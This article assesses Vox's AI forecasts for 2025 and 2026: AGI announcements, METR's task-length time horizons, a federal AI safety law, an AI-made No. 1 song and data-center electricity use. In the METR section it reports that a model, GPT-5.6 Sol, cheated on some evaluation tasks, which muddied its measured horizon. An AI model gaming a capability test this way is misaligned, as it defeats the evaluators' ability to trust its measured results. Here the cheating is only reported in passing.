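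If 1 percent was the right chance for the last six weeks and the risk was steady all year, the same calculation in reverse gives a chance of about 9 percent for the whole of 2025. This figure is rough, because rounding alone could move it to anywhere between 4 and 13 percent, and claims would be more likely around the launch of a big model than in a quiet month. Still, it is more reasonable to compare Matthews's 30 percent with 9 percent than with 1 percent. A forecast of 9 percent would have scored 0.008, compared with his 0.09.

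One year without a claim can't show whether 30 percent was too high. On average, 30 percent would be the better of the two forecasts only if the true chance was above 19.5 percent, halfway between them. A formal declaration would have complicated a lot for OpenAI, and the other companies were doing well without one, so a chance of one in five seems too high. Metaculus had chosen a fairer moment for its own comparison of forecasters. Its "spot" score used only the forecasts standing at a set time on 25 December 2024.

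Walsh and Matthews both overestimated the chance of announcements that did not come, but forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that AI researchers, the general public, forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone could therefore have been right to expect rapid progress and still have been wrong on both of Vox's questions, because OpenAI's choice of names and the companies' reluctance to claim AGI had little to do with how good the systems were.

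When he graded his prediction, Matthews wrote that he would be surprised if anyone claimed AGI in 2026 either, though he added that AI can always surprise him. Briefly's *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI*, by contrast, predicted that within a year an executive from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta would make the claim on stage, in front of a screen of test results. In February 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3, the post *AGI is Here* argued that these models could think, plan and pursue goals well enough to meet the standard its author would have set in 2018. But that was an individual's judgment, and Matthews's test required a formal claim from a company. Benaich's report, published in October 2026, still put AGI in the following year.

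## Four predictions for 2026 and where they stand

The 2026 list has three AI predictions, two by Samuel and one by Walsh, and a borderline one about electricity by Umair Irfan. It has no successor to the AGI prediction. One of Samuel's predictions concerns a measured ability, so its outcome doesn't depend on what a company names its model or says about it. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, has already published relevant measurements. Vox will grade the list at the end of December. Readers can also judge the other three predictions, about a law, a song and data centers, by what the forecasters could have known at New Year.

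### Sixteen hours of work

Samuel gave a 75 percent chance that, by the end of 2026, a leading AI system would succeed at least half the time on a task that takes people 16 hours. She based this on METR's best-known chart, which tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can do, and wrote that this length was doubling every seven months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable timing. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

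p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how many hours a person would need, and the AI system usually finishes several times faster.

Samuel's wording, read literally, is easier to satisfy than METR's measure because completing a single 16-hour task would be enough. AI systems tend to succeed reliably at some tasks of a given length and consistently fail at others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system could therefore pass the literal test with a horizon well below 16 hours. But Samuel's explanation is entirely about METR's horizon, so that is the fairer standard.

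When she wrote, METR's highest estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025. Reaching 16 hours from there takes 1.73 doublings (log₂(16/4.82)). That would take about 12 months, until late November 2026, if the estimate doubles every seven months, or about seven months, until June, if it doubles every four.

The slower pace would have left little time for delays. METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model, and it added Opus 4.5 to its results almost four weeks after the model's release. An estimate of 75 percent would have been too high if Samuel had been sure of the seven-month pace, but there were already signs of a faster one. On the tasks METR was then using, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 289 minutes, which works out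 to a doubling every 3.8 months.

The statistical study *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI systems have nearly as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was. The rise from 56 to 289 minutes came later, so this effect doesn't account for it.

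In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a forecast that implies almost the same probability as Samuel's. She predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below roughly 15 hours. That implies a little under an 80 percent chance that it would pass 16 hours. By March, her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative", she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

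### What METR measured in 2026

In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra gave the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data could not rule out that a model had already passed 16 hours.

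An analysis by METR (2026) shows how fragile these estimates had become. METR had just corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the figure for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

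The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When the analyst changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this improved its record. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, and a gentler curve can take longer to fall to 50 percent. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

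On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, the exact length in Samuel's prediction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and that METR described the result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Mythos Preview may well have fulfilled the prediction, but five tasks were too few to establish it.

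The next measurement, in June, was even less certain because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest figure is the safest for grading Samuel's prediction because it gives no credit for cheating, and it falls short of 16 hours.

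The best evidence came on 20 November, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A year of growth at that pace from Opus 4.5's level gives about 49 hours, which is consistent with the reported working week.

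If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon is two and a half times what Samuel needed. The remaining doubt is about the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, which is still more than Samuel needed.

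Adding the 35 percent reduction from a different curve would lower the figure to 11 hours, but both errors would have to be large and in the same direction. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The evidence therefore strongly indicates that the event has happened.

### What a 16-hour horizon means

Samuel warned readers not to conclude that AI would put them out of work by the end of 2026, because the chart measures success at "very particular tasks". The year's evidence supports that warning. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR also times people who are new to each task, who take longer than someone who already knows the project would.

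AI systems did worse when METR tested their judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they have no comparable supply of correct verdicts on philosophy or on which research to pursue.

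The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style horizons came from converting general benchmark scores into hours, not from METR's own measurements, and that conversion could account for some of the gap.

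OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. By that measure, the 50 percent horizon for research inside the company is a few hours rather than a week, a gap that is hard to dismiss. This doesn't affect whether Samuel's prediction came true, but it limits what readers should infer from it.

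### A federal law on AI safety

Samuel's other prediction, made with 90 percent confidence, was that Congress would not pass and Donald Trump would not sign any "comprehensive federal legislation primarily focused on AI safety". She had in mind a law requiring AI companies to implement safety plans. Narrower measures, such as AI provisions related to national defense, would not count.

Much of her reasoning concerned a dispute over state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace differing state rules. Samuel noted that nobody agreed on what the standard should contain, that the attempt to stop states from regulating AI was unpopular even among Republicans, and that technology companies were lobbying for looser rules. The Senate had rejected a similar attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium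 on state AI laws from a budget bill.

An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue a state or withhold money from it, but only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override the state's law. The White House therefore had a reason to want federal legislation on AI, though not the kind Samuel meant. A law that mainly cancelled state rules would be comprehensive without being primarily about safety. If it also required companies to publish safety plans, the grader would struggle to tell from her wording whether it counted.

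Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law in the three years after ChatGPT appeared. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of one passing the following year at one in five. The White House's hostility to regulation should lower that considerably, so her 90 percent confidence that none would pass was reasonable, and 95 percent would have been too.

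A last-minute law is also unlikely to count. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign a bill, so one that reaches Trump after 19 December could go unsigned until January. Samuel did not specify how to grade a bill that Congress passes in one year and the president signs in the next. Congress commonly attaches unrelated measures to the annual defense bill, which it often finishes in December, but an AI clause in that bill would be the sort of specific provision she excluded.

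### An AI song at No. 1

Walsh gave a 60 percent chance that a "primarily AI-generated song" would reach No. 1 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. By his definition, an AI system must generate the melody or arrangement and a substantial share of the vocals or instruments. The creators must acknowledge this publicly, or there must be credible reports of it. An AI song that people had polished would qualify, but a song that people wrote and recorded would not qualify just because a producer used AI for mastering or for one synthesizer sound.

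Because the prediction requires disclosure, Walsh could not count a hit made mostly with AI if the musicians kept quiet about it. "A substantial share" is also open to argument. A song with a human singer over an AI-generated backing track would probably qualify, though many listeners would think of it as the singer's work.

Walsh's main evidence was "Walk My Walk", a track by the AI act Breaking Rust that had topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. That chart counts only paid downloads of country songs, and so few people still buy downloads that a few thousand sales can be enough to lead it. Leading it is weak evidence that a song can top the Hot 100, which covers every genre and combines streams, radio play and sales. Reaching number one there usually takes tens of millions of streams in a week, and often heavy radio play as well.

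He also cited the streaming service Deezer's report that AI generated a third of the tracks uploaded to it each day. But uploading a song costs almost nothing, and most uploads find hardly any listeners. Deezer put AI music at only about 0.5 percent of streams in 2025. Walsh recognized that making the music was easier than getting people to listen to it, but he expected novelty to help at least one song find an audience.

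Usually no more than about 20 songs reach No. 1 in a year, most of them by established stars, and radio stations and streaming services could refuse to promote an AI track. Novelty might still bring one song a huge audience for a week. Walsh ended his case by saying that anything that can go viral "eventually will", but that is a reason to expect a No. 1 someday, and the forecast covered only twelve months. Given what was known at New Year, 60 percent was much too high, and about 10 percent would have been easier to defend.

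### Data centers and electricity

Irfan gave an 80 percent chance that data centers would use less than 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2026. He started from an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the total. He expected local opposition and component shortages to slow data center construction, and new power plants to hold down the centers' share by increasing the total.

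The item is borderline because data centers also store files, stream video and run ordinary websites. AI accounts for much of their growth but not most of the electricity they used in 2024.

The IEA's figures imply that the world used about 27,700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. If that total grows by 3.5 percent a year, 3 percent of it in 2026 will be about 890 terawatt-hours. To use that much, data centers would have to more than double their 2024 consumption, which means growing by about 46 percent a year. The IEA found that their consumption grew by about 12 percent a year over the previous five years. At that rate, they would use only about 1.8 percent of the total in 2026, and even at 30 percent a year, they would use about 2.4 percent.

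In January 2024 the IEA said that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency together might use 620 to 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026. The top of that range is above the threshold, which is some reason for caution, but the range includes cryptocurrency and Irfan's starting figure did not. In April 2025 the agency projected that data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, still just under 3 percent of the total. Irfan therefore gave a one in five chance to something the IEA did not expect even by 2030. A forecast of 95 percent or more would have fit the evidence better.

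He did not specify whose figures would settle the question or how to treat cryptocurrency. Full figures for 2026 can't exist before 2027, so the scorecard will have to rely on an estimate. That should matter little unless the estimate is close to 3 percent.
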